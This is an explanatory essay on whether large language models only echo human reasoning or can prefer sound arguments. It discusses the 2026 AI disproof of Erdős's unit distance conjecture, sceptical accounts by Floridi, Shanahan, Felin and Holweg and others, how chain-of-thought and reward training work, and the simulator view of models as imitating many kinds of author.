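# Whether language models only echo human reasoning, and whether they can choose which reasoning to reproduce

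## What the claim says and how a language model produces an argument

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on models of this kind. A model's output often has the form of an argument, with premises, steps and a conclusion. Some philosophers and computer scientists hold that when a model writes a good argument, it only reproduces reasoning that people put into its training texts, and that it cannot tell a good argument from a bad one. Others disagree. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026), for example, argues that a simulation of human reasoning can itself be a form of reasoning and can yield new information.

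The two camps disagree about a proof from May 2026. In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In a suitably scaled square grid, the number of such pairs grows only just faster than n, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement makes it grow substantially faster. On 20 May OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample, which Quanta Magazine (2026) described as the first historically significant proof by an AI model. Nine mathematicians checked it and published a simplified version. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for some fixed ε above zero, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) unit distances, whereas Erdős had expected the exponent to fall towards 1. His grid uses a single number system,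 the complex numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers, and brings more and more primes into the calculation. The new proof keeps the primes fixed and uses an infinite sequence of ever larger number systems.

Nobody disputes the proof. Arul Shankar, one of the nine, took it to show that current models can have "original ingenious ideas". He had read the model's working text and reports that it ran quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics until it reached the crucial one, then developed the proof methodically. The blogger vzocca draws the opposite conclusion from the same record in *A Discovery by Accident?*. The post argues that every technique in the proof already existed, and that the model combined them by the same operation that at other times produces errors, such as giving George Washington Einstein's birthday. On this view, the result happened to be true this time,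 and it took human checkers to establish that.

Both readings have a weakness. Shankar knew which idea would work when he read the working text, and a text that looks like a search need not record one. The blogger's reading requires a great deal of luck, because a generator that combined techniques without regard to whether they fit would almost never produce pages of correct algebraic number theory. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Science News' *AI cracked an Erdős math problem. Now experts want guardrails* that his team ran the prompt through the model multiple times, which sounds like fewer attempts than pure chance would need. So something in the model probably makes valid steps more likely. It is harder to say whether it responds to soundness or only to what mathematicians usually write next.

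### Two claims in one

Logicians call an argument valid when the conclusion follows from the premises, and sound when it is valid and the premises are also true. "All fish can fly; a trout is a fish; so a trout can fly" is valid but not sound. In these terms the sceptical view comes apart into two claims:

- The **borrowed-soundness claim**: a model's sound arguments are sound only because the human texts it imitates were.
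- The **no-choice claim**: a model cannot prefer one line of reasoning to another because it is the better one. A line of reasoning is a series of steps from premises to a conclusion, and it may compete with other series on the same question.

Writers often make both claims together. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, attribute models' apparent reasoning to human texts "that encode reasoning structures", and add that models "cannot discern truth or verify explanations".

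Yet either claim can be true without the other. Suppose a student has memorised every proof in a library and devised none, but when two books give rival proofs of a theorem and one has a gap, she always recites the other. She prefers the better argument even though all her sound arguments are borrowed. Now suppose a program strings statements of geometry together at random and, very rarely, prints a correct proof that no book contains. That proof's soundness doesn't come from any human text, and the program has no preference for it over its incorrect output.

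The blogger vzocca's reading of the unit distance proof comes close to the second case, perhaps closer than vzocca intended. vzocca grants that the combination was new. Correct steps can easily be combined into an incorrect proof, so if luck made this combination sound, the earlier texts did not. This reading defends the claim that the model does not choose which reasoning to reproduce, but it gives up the claim that the soundness is borrowed from earlier texts, at least for the proof as a whole.

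Both thoughts are much older than computers. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes observed that magpies and parrots can utter words but cannot show that they think what they say. He argued that a machine might emit words when someone touched it, but would never arrange them variously enough to answer the sense of whatever people said in its presence. Today's chatbots more or less meet that test, so the dispute has moved from the output to the process behind it (the current catchphrase is "stochastic parrot"). In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, had no pretensions to originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to perform. Alan Turing replied in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950) by asking who can be certain that their own original work did not grow from a seed planted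 by teaching, or result from following well-known general principles. He added that machines frequently took him by surprise. This is a good answer to Lovelace and hence to the borrowed-soundness claim, or at least it puts humans in the same position. It is a weaker answer to the no-choice claim, because a machine can surprise its maker without being able to tell whether the surprising result is true.

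### From tokens to an argument

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the network computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. An argument of three hundred tokens takes three hundred draws, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of the tokens drawn. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) describes models as implicit Markov kernels. A Markov kernel is a rule that assigns to each state (here, the text so far) a probability for every possible next state.

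A setting called temperature, T, governs the draw. The software raises each probability p to the power 1/T, then divides by the sum of the results so that they again add up to one:

new pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / (p₁^(1/T) + p₂^(1/T) + … )

Suppose the text so far is "All whales are mammals. Moby Dick is a whale. So Moby Dick is a", and only three tokens can come next.

| Next token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 (unchanged) | T = 2 |
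|---|---|---|---|
| mammal | 78% | 60% | 47% |
| whale | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| fish | 2% | 10% | 19% |

As T approaches zero, the software comes to pick the most likely token every time, which is called greedy decoding. Temperature never changes the ranking of the candidate tokens. It can make each choice more or less typical, but it cannot favour a token for being the right conclusion. If the network had ranked "fish" highest, a low temperature would have made the mistake nearly certain. Any sensitivity to whether an argument is sound must therefore come from how the network computes its probabilities.

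Much of the dispute is about how a language model produces its output. Floridi and colleagues illustrate the statistical account with a question about the first person on the Moon, which the model answers with "Neil Armstrong" because that is the most common completion in its training data. This seems a fair description of how a model produces a sentence that people have written thousands of times. But a page of argument about a new problem has never occurred before, so there are no earlier completions to count, and the network has to extend the regularities of its training texts to a new case. It might do so by storing phrases or templates of argument, or by computing what follows from what. All of these can improve prediction, so the statement "It only predicts the next token" correctly describes the model's task but leaves open how the model performs it.

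Language models are trained in stages that reward different things. A **base model** has learned only to predict the next token of existing text. Developers run human writing through the network and adjust its internal numbers, the weights, so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. At this stage, if the human author committed a fallacy, predicting that fallacy counts as correct. **Post-training** then turns the base model into an assistant or a reasoning model.

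A **chain of thought** is the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. Each new token depends on all the text so far, so earlier steps become input for later ones. Adding "let's think step by step" to a prompt often raises accuracy on problems with several steps, which Floridi and colleagues attribute to output that mimics how people set out their working. A **reasoning model** is a model trained, largely by reward, to write a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was an early example, and the model that produced the unit distance proof was also a reasoning model.

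The reward is often a **verifiable reward**, given when the model's answer passes an automatic check. In a simple version, the software samples several attempts at a problem and compares each final answer with a known solution, or runs the program that the model wrote against a set of tests. It scores a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, then adjusts the weights to make the passing attempts more likely. This training rewards correctness directly, which the training of a base model never does. But it checks only the answer, so a chain of reasoning that contains a bad step and still reaches the right answer gets the same reward as a sound one. Researchers disagree over whether such training creates new reasoning or brings out reasoning that the base model could already produce.

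### What "echo" can mean

In its plainest sense, the claim means that the model **repeats a text**. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the online database of those problems, found that the model had turned up solutions already in print, as vzocca recounts. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, most of the help that models have given on Erdős problems was literature search of this sort, though in at least two cases a model built an original and valid proof with little human input. To check for repetition, people look for an earlier text. If they find one, the credit for the sound reasoning belongs to its author. Failing to find one is weaker evidence of originality, since a search can miss a paraphrase. Some cases fall in between. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro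 solves another Erdős problem* reports that earlier proofs may have influenced the model's answer to problem 281, while the mathematician Terence Tao judged its proof "rather different".

An echo can also be a pattern of argument with new content. When a user asks why a car will not start on a cold morning, a model may list a weak battery and thickened oil, then say the battery is the most likely cause. Floridi and colleagues regard even that last step as a conversational move the model has learned from many explanations of the same form. An argument of the form "Every A is a B; x is an A; so x is a B" is valid whatever terms fill it, but it is sound only if its premises are also true. A model that only refilled patterns could take valid forms from human texts, but it would have to get its true premises from somewhere else. To detect this kind of echo, researchers keep the logical form of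 a problem and change the names, numbers or wording. If accuracy drops, the model was probably relying on those familiar details.

Or the model may **apply a learned procedure**. Varoquaux (2024), in *Do AIs reason or recite?*, repeats an example from Thomas McCoy and co-authors: a model may calculate (9/5)x + 32 very well and (7/5)x + 31 badly, because the first formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit and appears all over the internet. A system with a general procedure for multiplying and adding would do equally well on both. The example concerns models from at least two years ago, but it is still a good test to try cases outside the range of the training examples and look inside the network for the steps of the procedure. If the steps are there, "echo" is an odd word for what the model does. A pupil who learned long division from a teacher solves a new problem by dividing, and nobody says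 the teacher got the answer right.

The borrowed-soundness claim is therefore fully supported only when a model repeats text. People easily confuse repeating text with applying a learned procedure. Bubeck told Castelvecchi (2026), in *Nature*, that a year earlier people had thought models "could never go beyond their training data". That is true by definition when a model recites text, but false whenever it applies a learned procedure to a new case.

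### What "choose" can mean

In the weakest sense, choosing is **selection**, meaning any process that produces one line of reasoning when others were possible. Every language model selects in this sense, because each token it draws excludes the others, just as a roulette wheel selects one number and excludes the rest. The mechanism alone is enough evidence for this.

**Selection by soundness** is a stricter standard. The line of reasoning a model produces must depend on which line is sound, and not only on which is common or fits the prompt. Ordinary accuracy is weak evidence for it, because in most writing about arithmetic or geography the common answer is also the true one, so a model that favored common answers would score well. Experiments that separate soundness from familiarity provide better evidence, for instance by pairing a sound argument with a flawed one that is just as fluent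 and more familiar. The selection may also have been done by people. The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood pointed out to Science News that OpenAI does not share the occasions on which its model failed or produced flawed proofs, and The Decoder cites a database of attempts on Erdős problems with a success rate of one to two percent. If people sift through a hundred attempts and publish the one that works, they are the ones selecting for soundness. A published proof is therefore little evidence of the model's own preference until somebody reports how many runs failed.

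The most demanding sense is **choice for a reason**, which means accepting a line of reasoning because one takes its premises to support its conclusion. A proof checker, a program that tests each step of a formal proof against fixed rules, rejects invalid proofs more reliably than any mathematician, but few people would say that it takes the premises to support anything. Philosophers disagree about what it lacks. Some require understanding or consciousness, while others require only the right causal link between representing the premises and reaching the conclusion. Researchers can investigate the causal link by changing a premise or an intermediate step and checking whether the answer changes with it, or by tracing the computation inside the network. The model's own account of its steps is not enough evidence by itself. *State over Tokens* (2025) gathers studies in which the reasoning text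 omitted factors that had affected the final answer, although such text often reads like a logical derivation.

The no-choice claim inherits this ambiguity in the words "because it is the better one". vzocca's claim that the generator "cannot aim at truth" means that it cannot select arguments by their soundness, and a well-controlled experiment could prove this wrong. A philosopher might accept such an experiment, agree that models favour sound arguments, and still deny that they accept an argument for a reason. Test scores alone will not settle that disagreement, because it is about what accepting something for a reason requires.

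## The case that models borrow their soundness and cannot choose

The usual case for the borrowed-soundness claim is an argument about training. Sceptics word it in different ways, but most of them rely on something like these steps:

1. Training raises the probability that a base model gives to text like the text people have written.
2. People have written a great deal of sound argument.
3. So the text that a model is likely to produce often looks like sound argument, and some of it is sound.
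4. Nothing in the process refers to truth or validity.
5. So when a model's argument is sound, the soundness comes from the human arguments it resembles.

Hardly anyone disputes the first two steps, and the third follows from them, so the argument depends mostly on the fourth. That step also supports the claim that models cannot choose which reasoning to reproduce, because a process in which nothing refers to validity seems to have no way to prefer a valid argument. Floridi and colleagues give the example of a model trained only on astrological texts, which would give astrologically plausible answers. It would work the same way as any other model, and only its texts would be worse.

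### Explaining a fault and testing the explanation

Floridi and colleagues give the fullest defence of both claims. Their subject is abduction, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's name for reasoning from an effect to a likely cause. Someone who comes home to a wet lawn may suppose that it rained, but a sprinkler could also have wet the grass, so the conclusion is only plausible. Inference to the best explanation adds a comparison between possible explanations. A friend may have borrowed a missing laptop, but footprints by the window and a broken lock make burglary the better explanation.

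The chatbot's answer about the car that won't start on a cold morning looks like an inference of this second kind. Floridi and colleagues have the model choose the battery "based on your description", although the driver has described nothing except the cold. The choice can't be based on a comparison with the evidence, which supports their view that the phrase is a conversational habit. But they wrote the answer themselves, so it illustrates their account without testing it. They add that models do well on such questions because the best explanation is also the most common one. When a patient has an unusual combination of symptoms, a model may name a familiar disease and miss the right one. It also tends to guess when a careful person would ask for more information, which they call over-abduction.

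Behind the example is a distinction that the philosopher Hans Reichenbach drew in 1938 between discovering a hypothesis and justifying it. Floridi and colleagues hold that models only do the discovering. They put the point in terms of Bayes' theorem, which tells a reasoner how to revise a probability in the light of evidence:

P(h | e) ∝ P(e | h) × P(h)

Here P(h) is the probability of hypothesis h before seeing the evidence e, P(e | h) is the probability of e if h is true, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose that on cold mornings weak batteries cause 60% of failures to start, and blocked fuel causes 10%. The driver then mentions that the starter motor spins briskly, which happens in 5% of the battery cases and 90% of the fuel cases. The products are 0.03 for the battery and 0.09 for the fuel, so blocked fuel is now three times as likely as a weak battery. According to Floridi and colleagues,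 a model samples from what was plausible beforehand and has no outside feedback to revise it.

But the driver's remark about the starter motor is in the prompt, and every token the model writes depends on the prompt, so anyone can test whether the remark changes the diagnosis. If the model still blames the battery, it is echoing the usual diagnosis. If it switches to the fuel, it has either weighed the evidence or followed a pattern from mechanics' writing that gives the same result. An invented machine would be better than a car for telling these two apart, because mechanics write about starter motors all the time.

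Testing an explanation can also mean collecting new evidence. A chatbot without tools can't put a meter on the battery, but neither can a mechanic on the telephone, and nobody concludes that the mechanic isn't reasoning. This kind of testing matters much less in mathematics. The nine mathematicians who checked the unit distance proof needed to examine only the proof.

One objection is that models sometimes outperform people. GPT-4 did very well in professional examinations, and one study found that GPT-3 and GPT-4 matched or beat people at some abstract analogies. Floridi and colleagues reply that the training texts may have contained many similar problems, perhaps including verbal descriptions of the study's visual puzzles. A model may also combine many approaches from its texts, and the combination may be more reliable than any one of them. They compare the model to a student who has seen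 many worked solutions and can solve a new problem in the same format, but fails when the format changes.

The student comparison makes a prediction, which is a strength, but the rest of the reply relies on what the training texts may have contained. If every success is explained by similar text in the training data and every failure by its absence, no result could count against the account. The stack of paper also weakens the case, because several authors' approaches can together yield a sound argument when none was enough alone, and then no human text had the soundness of the whole.

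Floridi and colleagues also concede that models often score near the human level at choosing the best explanation when a test supplies the candidates, such as two endings that might explain the middle of a story. They attribute this to patterns that match people's preferences among explanations. This may be right, since one of the papers they cite here investigates how models answer multiple-choice questions without seeing the question. A model that can do that is probably picking up cues in the options.

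### Form, truth and validity

The best-known image for the sceptical view, the stochastic parrot, comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Gebru and two co-authors. They describe a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words from its training data, using information about how words combine but without any reference to meaning. They hold that models succeed only at tasks that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form. In an interview with Tech Brew (2021), Bender stressed that English speakers supply the meaning themselves when they see well-formed English.

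Manipulating form can still achieve a lot in argument, because validity depends only on form, which is all a proof checker examines. Form alone can't supply true premises about the world, so the parrot image is a stronger objection to models as sources of fact than to models as reasoners, though people use it against both.

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, comes close to making this distinction. Floridi and colleagues take their example of the first person on the Moon from him, and he gives two others. A model completes "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star", and a sentence about where Frodo Baggins went after the destruction of the ring with "the Shire". Neil Armstrong's walk is a fact about the real world, Frodo's return is a fact about a fictional one, and the little star is barely a fact at all. In all three cases, the model is doing the same thing, producing likely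 words. Shanahan concludes that its internal mechanisms "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth", because a bare model has no access to any reality to check its words against.

Shanahan finds it harder to say whether models reason, since the validity of an argument doesn't depend on its subject matter. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky, whatever a squirgle is. So a model's isolation from the world doesn't stop it from reasoning validly. Shanahan still attributes models' correct reasoning to mimicry of well-formed arguments in the training texts or the prompt. He contrasts this with a theorem prover, a program whose computational steps mirror the steps of the inference. He writes that fully trusting a model's arguments would require taking the model apart and finding a mechanism of that kind, though he doesn't claim that none exists.

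This leaves a gap in premise 4. The formula for training a base model contains no term for truth or validity, but the resulting network could still be sensitive to both. Natural selection has no term for accurate eyesight, yet eagles see very well because those with better sight catch more rabbits and so leave more offspring. Something similar could happen in prediction. Suppose a training text contains the sum 4,817 + 2,356 = 7,173. Few sums of this length appear often enough to be worth memorising, so a network that can add will predict such texts better than one that cannot. Premise 2 then supports the opposing view, because the more correct reasoning people have written, the more a model can improve its predictions by working out what follows from what.

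Training also favours authors' common mistakes, so a base model would at best be sensitive to what competent authors write. Even when computing the answer would help, a network may learn a simpler shortcut that works most of the time. Whether training produces the procedure or the shortcut has to be tested by experiment, and the result may well differ from task to task.

Premise 4 is also out of date for reasoning models. A verifiable reward depends on whether the answer is correct, so part of their training does refer to truth. Floridi and colleagues point out that GPT-5.1 still produces text token by token, and that its hidden working consists of further tokens with which the model prompts itself. This is correct, but it describes how the model produces text rather than how developers set its weights. They also write that successive GPT models have added nothing extraordinary apart from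 scale and broader data, which leaves out training by reward. Shanahan did discuss post-training, and argued that tuning a model to people's ratings produces the equivalent of a model trained on extra texts by the raters. That argument does not easily apply to a reward from an automatic check, because no person has to write or approve the text that earns it. A sceptic can answer that such a reward only picks out reasoning the base model had already learned from people. That may be right, but it adds a premise that researchers dispute.

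### Imitated steps

A chain of thought might seem to count against the sceptics, since the model appears to work its way to the answer. Shao and Cheng (2025), in *CoT is Not True Reasoning, It Is Just a Tight Constraint*, try to explain it as imitation. In their account, the request to think step by step restricts the model to continuations that look like worked solutions. With the steps as further input, the answer A to a question Q has the probability

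P(A | Q, instruction, s₁, …, sₖ)

where s₁ to sₖ are the steps. Texts that look like worked solutions tend to end in correct answers, so accuracy can rise even if the model deduces nothing.

Shao and Cheng list five marks of true reasoning, including the ability to use abstract symbols independently of their surface form and to detect inconsistencies in unfamiliar settings. They ran no experiments, and they present only a hypothetical table comparing true reasoning with imitation. In their most useful example, they say a model may add three-digit numbers correctly by imitating how people carry digits, but would probably fail at arithmetic in a radically different system of symbols because it can't derive that system's rules.

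If the prompt included the rules and a few examples, this would be a fair test of whether the model can do more than repeat familiar steps. Without the rules, a person would fail too. The addition example is weaker than it looks, because a model that carries digits correctly in new sums is like the pupil who has learned long division.

*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* turns the sceptical view into something researchers could measure. The training objective does not require a model to treat logically equivalent texts alike, so the only logic in its output, according to the paper, is the logic of its data. A reasoner in the full sense should be unmoved by changes that make no logical difference. Take the argument about Moby Dick again, and put the premise about Moby Dick before the one about whales. The probabilities for the next token ought to stay the same. Suppose that they shift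 a little:

| Next token | Original order | Premises swapped |
|---|---|---|
| mammal | 60% | 50% |
| whale | 30% | 35% |
| fish | 10% | 15% |

The total variation distance between the two columns is half the sum of the differences, ½ × (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.10. The paper uses ε for an upper limit on this distance across all rewordings that preserve the logic, so a perfectly stable model would have an ε of zero. It uses δ for rules of inference. A model respects a rule to within δ if it always gives the conclusion a probability of at least 1 − δ. In the example, "mammal" gets as little as 50%, so δ is at least 0.5.

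A large δ on the second measure can mean that the model gives probability to other valid sentences, which is not a logical mistake. For example, "So Moby Dick is a whale" is dull after that premise, but it is valid. The first measure is better but has a similar weakness, because a rewording that leaves the logic unchanged may still change what a sensible person would write next.

The paper's description of a model as a Markov kernel doesn't by itself show that the model can't reason validly. A theorem prover on a laptop also moves to a next state that depends only on its present state, and it reasons validly every time. The paper acknowledges that nobody knows whether language models can in principle enforce logical structure, though it cites research that suggests they can't. It proposes to find out by training small models on artificial data whose logic the researchers control.

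Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has a version of this view that accounts for reasoning models. His working hypothesis, described in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), is that these models perform "approximate retrieval" across their training texts. He places this between pattern matching and reasoning, but nearer to pattern matching. He suggests that the chain of thought is like the mumbling people do to jog their memory, where the exact words hardly matter as long as they bring up something useful. Some models have reached correct answers after writing meaningless tokens. Training by reward supplies many examples of what good steps look like, and the model combines such steps into a plausible result that a check can then confirm or reject.

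Long arguments are hard to stitch together without error. If a proof has 300 steps, and each step independently has a 99% chance of following from the earlier ones, the whole proof is valid about 5% of the time. At 99.9% per step, the figure is about 74%. A system that often produces long valid proofs must therefore place its pieces very accurately or repair its errors along the way, unless something else discards the failures. Kambhampati notes that many successful systems include ordinary software that checks the model's output, and his account looks strong for those systems. OpenAI's Bubeck told the magazine that the unit distance proof came from the model's own chain of thought, without a proof checker. OpenAI has published only a rewritten summary of that text, so outsiders can't see how many pieces the model tried and dropped.

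"Retrieval" suggests that the soundness was already in the texts, while "approximate" allows the model to fit old steps to a new problem. Both sceptical claims could still be true if the fit is loose and a checker catches the errors. But if the model itself gets the fit right hundreds of times in a row, retrieval does not fully explain its success.

### Galileo, flight and the majority view

Felin and Holweg support the no-choice claim in *Theory Is All You Need* by imagining a language model in 1633, the year the Inquisition tried Galileo, trained on everything published by then. Most of the astronomy in its training texts, from Aristotle and Ptolemy to Johannes de Sacrobosco's popular textbook, puts the Earth at the centre of the cosmos. Copernicus's book may be included, but geocentric texts vastly outnumber it. Felin and Holweg argue that the model would restate the consensus and call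 Galileo's view delusional. They argue that it could not distinguish his claim, which only seemed delusional, from the astrology of the eminent astronomer Tycho Brahe, which really was. In their view, a model gets things right only because people have stated the truth more often than the falsehood.

Felin and Holweg illustrate the point with the history of flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte argued that human flight was impossible, because no bird heavier than 50 pounds could fly and the largest fliers already struggled to take off. The astronomer Simon Newcomb and the physicist Lord Kelvin agreed with his conclusion. Otto Lilienthal died in 1896 while trying to fly. In 1903, after Samuel Langley's machine had failed, the *New York Times* estimated that powered flight would take between one million and ten million years. The Wright brothers flew about nine weeks later. Anyone who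 based their beliefs on the available evidence would have bet against them. Felin and Holweg call a belief like the Wrights' a data-belief asymmetry, because it goes beyond the existing data and leads people to run experiments that produce new data. They argue that a model can't form such a belief, because it only has the statistics of what people have already said.

Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull made a broader charge in the *New York Times* in March 2023. They wrote that machine learning systems can learn either that the earth is flat or that it is round, because they deal only in probabilities that change over time. In their view, intelligence consists in explaining, which includes saying what could not be the case. They concluded that a system with no limits on what it can learn can't distinguish the possible from the impossible.

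This is true of training, but it isn't much of a criticism. A child can also learn that the earth is flat if everybody says so, and a system that could only conclude that the earth is round would not be learning from evidence. It is harder to say what happens to a model that has read both accounts and the evidence for each, but there is some reason to expect it to favor the round-earth account. Flat-earth writers have to explain away time zones, eclipses and long-distance flights, which other people describe constantly, so a model that represents the earth as round should predict a great deal of ordinary text more easily. This is a reason to look for such an effect, but it doesn't prove that one exists.

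Felin and Holweg's argument assumes that the majority view in the training texts determines the model's answer. But a view that is rare in those texts overall may still be the most likely continuation of a particular prompt. After three paragraphs of careful argument from Galileo's observations, the usual next sentence is a conclusion that fits them. A sceptic can accept this and say that the prompt's author made the choice. But many questions, such as a new sum, have no majority answer because nobody has asked them before. The unit distance proof went further, since most mathematicians who had a view expected the opposite result.

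The history also supports Felin and Holweg less than they suppose. By 1633 Galileo's observations of Venus had refuted Ptolemy's system, but they were compatible with Brahe's, in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth. If the Earth moves, the nearer stars should appear to shift slightly over a year, but astronomers did not measure that shift until the 1830s. The argument Galileo valued most, from the tides, was unsound. So a reader in 1633 who weighed the arguments perfectly might have suspended judgement. A model that sided with Galileo would have picked the eventual winner, but that would not show it could prefer the sounder argument, which is the ability the no-choice claim denies. The experts of the time also failed the test. A Vatican Observatory post, which quotes the thought experiment with some sympathy, points out how much the imagined model's verdict sounds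 like "foolish and absurd in philosophy", the judgement of the Church's own experts on the Sun-centred view. One can run the experiment by training a model only on old texts and questioning it.

The case of flight mixes two abilities, gathering new data and spotting a flaw in an argument. The Wrights got their data from gliders and a wind tunnel, and Felin and Holweg are right that a model confined to text could not have obtained it. But a reader can spot the flaw in LeConte's argument without doing an experiment. Birds fly by muscle, so a limit on their weight tells us little about a machine with an engine. His argument would therefore make a good test for a language model. It is fluent, and eminent people endorsed its conclusion, so a model that only followed authority and frequency ought to accept it despite the flaw.

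Felin and Holweg admit that they picked the flight example opportunistically, knowing how it turned out. Many inventors have also gone beyond the data by believing in perpetual motion against all the evidence. Unlike them, the Wrights had a good analysis of the problem, which they divided into lift, propulsion and steering. If that analysis made their belief reasonable, the no-choice claim should depend on whether a model can recognise a good analysis, and little on the number of texts on each side.

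### Disagreements among the sceptics, and predictions that could fail

Defenders of these claims disagree about how much models can do. Felin and Holweg think the phrase "stochastic parrots" underestimates them, and *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) likewise calls current models "surely more than" that. But Felin and Holweg hold that models produce new knowledge only by fluke. Floridi and colleagues recommend models as a source of hypotheses that people have overlooked, and they cite a study in which GPT-based assistants suggested explanations of a crime that investigators found novel and worth exploring. These two assessments seem incompatible, unless a novel hypothesis worth exploring doesn't count as new knowledge until somebody confirms it.

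In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) says he was asking when the word "belief" is appropriate. He denies ever meaning that a chatbot is just a next-token predictor and therefore can't have beliefs, though some readers use his work that way. He thinks people first learned to talk of beliefs in situations like going over to a pot to see whether it is full of water, which a simple chatbot can't do. In his view, the word becomes more fitting as engineers add images, web searches or a robot body. Floridi and colleagues instead think such additions only confirm what the model lacked. They also use the Moon example to support a firmer verdict on reasoning than Shanahan gives.

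Several of these authors have made claims that experiments could refute. Felin and Holweg, for instance, say that models do much worse than people on slightly reworded versions of the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about whether to switch doors in a game show.

| Source | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Floridi and colleagues | A model fails when a familiar kind of puzzle gets a new twist | Accuracy holds up under twists that are new to the training texts |
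| Felin and Holweg | A model trained on texts up to 1633 repeats the majority view | It backs a minority view when the argument for that view is better |
| Shao and Cheng | A model fails at arithmetic in a radically unfamiliar notation | It succeeds with only the rules and a few examples in the prompt |
| *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* | Rewordings that preserve the logic change the model's output | The output stays stable on new material |
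| Kambhampati, in Quanta Magazine | Reasoning breaks down beyond the range that training covered | Accuracy stays level as problems grow far longer |

Some of this evidence is ageing. Kambhampati's prediction draws on a 2025 Apple study in which the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed on puzzles above a certain complexity. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that those results came from a training quirk in now-obsolete models, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. He works for OpenAI, so an independent team should repeat the test before anyone relies on his claim. Kambhampati accepts that newer models get further before they fail. But if the limit can move with every release, a success at any given length shows only that a guess about the limit was wrong, and the prediction is worth little until he or someone else names a length in advance.

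High scores can overstate how well a model reasons. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and her colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute found that reasoning models could do very well on a set of visual analogy puzzles by using surface-level shortcuts. Even a correct answer to a reworded puzzle might come from a shortcut that still works after the rewording. Shanahan proposed a more demanding test in 2022, in which researchers would look inside the network for a mechanism whose steps correspond to the steps of the inference. If they found one and showed that the model's answers depended on it, a sceptic could no longer say that nothing in the process was sensitive to validity, even if the model had learned the mechanism from human texts.

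## The view that a model imitates many reasoners and the prompt selects among them

The training texts come from millions of people who disagree with one another and reason with varying care, though sceptics often treat them as the work of one author who held the majority's opinions. This variety is the basis of a middle position, on which a base model does imitate, but has learned to imitate many kinds of author. The text so far determines which kind it continues. A bad argument may therefore be an accurate imitation of a bad reasoner, and the same model might have produced a good argument from a different prompt.

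### An encyclopedia with three kinds of author

In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), the computer scientist Jacob Andreas illustrates the idea with an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of propositions, A, and another third believe a different set, B. The rest believe everything in both sets, even where the two contradict each other. Each article has one author and lists ten propositions that the author believes. Andreas generated 10,000 such articles and trained a small neural network to predict them, without telling it who wrote each article.

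The network's output as a whole contradicted itself, as the encyclopedia did. But 31% of the articles it generated fitted an A author and 33% a B author. The remaining 36% fitted only an author who believed everything. To produce articles like these, the network must use the first few propositions to predict what sort of author wrote the rest. Andreas found this information inside the network: a simple classifier could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's state at the fifth token. When he set the network's starting state to the average for A articles, it produced A propositions 89% of the time, so the network was also using the information.

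In symbols, the probability of the next stretch of text is a sum over kinds of author a:

P(next | text so far) = Σₐ P(a | text so far) × P(next | text so far, a)

The first factor is how likely each kind of author is, given the text so far. The second is how likely that kind of author is to write a particular continuation. A prompt can greatly change the answer by changing only the first factor.

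Lists of propositions aren't arguments, so the toy case shows only that prediction can produce this kind of structure. Andreas also discusses a test of real models, using questions whose most common answer on the internet is false. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of the model's answers were true. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith raised this to 58%, and one full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%. Neither prompt contained information about the test questions, so the model could already produce the extra true answers. Even with the Professor Smith prompt, the model still got 42% of the questions wrong. That prompt also combined a description of the professor with examples of truthful answers, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

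Andreas thinks that a model trained on text by people with incompatible beliefs has no beliefs as a whole, and that any beliefs belong to the authors it is imitating at the time. So he doesn't conclude that the model believed the true answers.

### Simulators and roles

*Simulators*, published in 2022 by the pseudonymous writer Janus, gave this view its best-known terms. It calls a GPT model a simulator and the characters in its output simulacra. The model is usually compared to the laws of physics, which govern people and rocks alike but have no goals of their own. A GPT model likewise doesn't seem to pursue goals across everything it writes, although a suitable prompt can make it write as somebody who has goals. *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, by Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), treats a chatbot's conversation as role-play.

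The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Janus' Simulators*, retells a story about a user who asked a model a question and got a stupid answer. The user then asked how a super-smart AI would answer the question, and got a smart one. On Janus's view, the model's first response was an attempt to complete a text containing the question, not to answer it. The story is weak evidence, because a second attempt may be better by luck. No super-smart AI had written any of the training texts, so the prompt can only have selected people's ideas of how such a machine would write.

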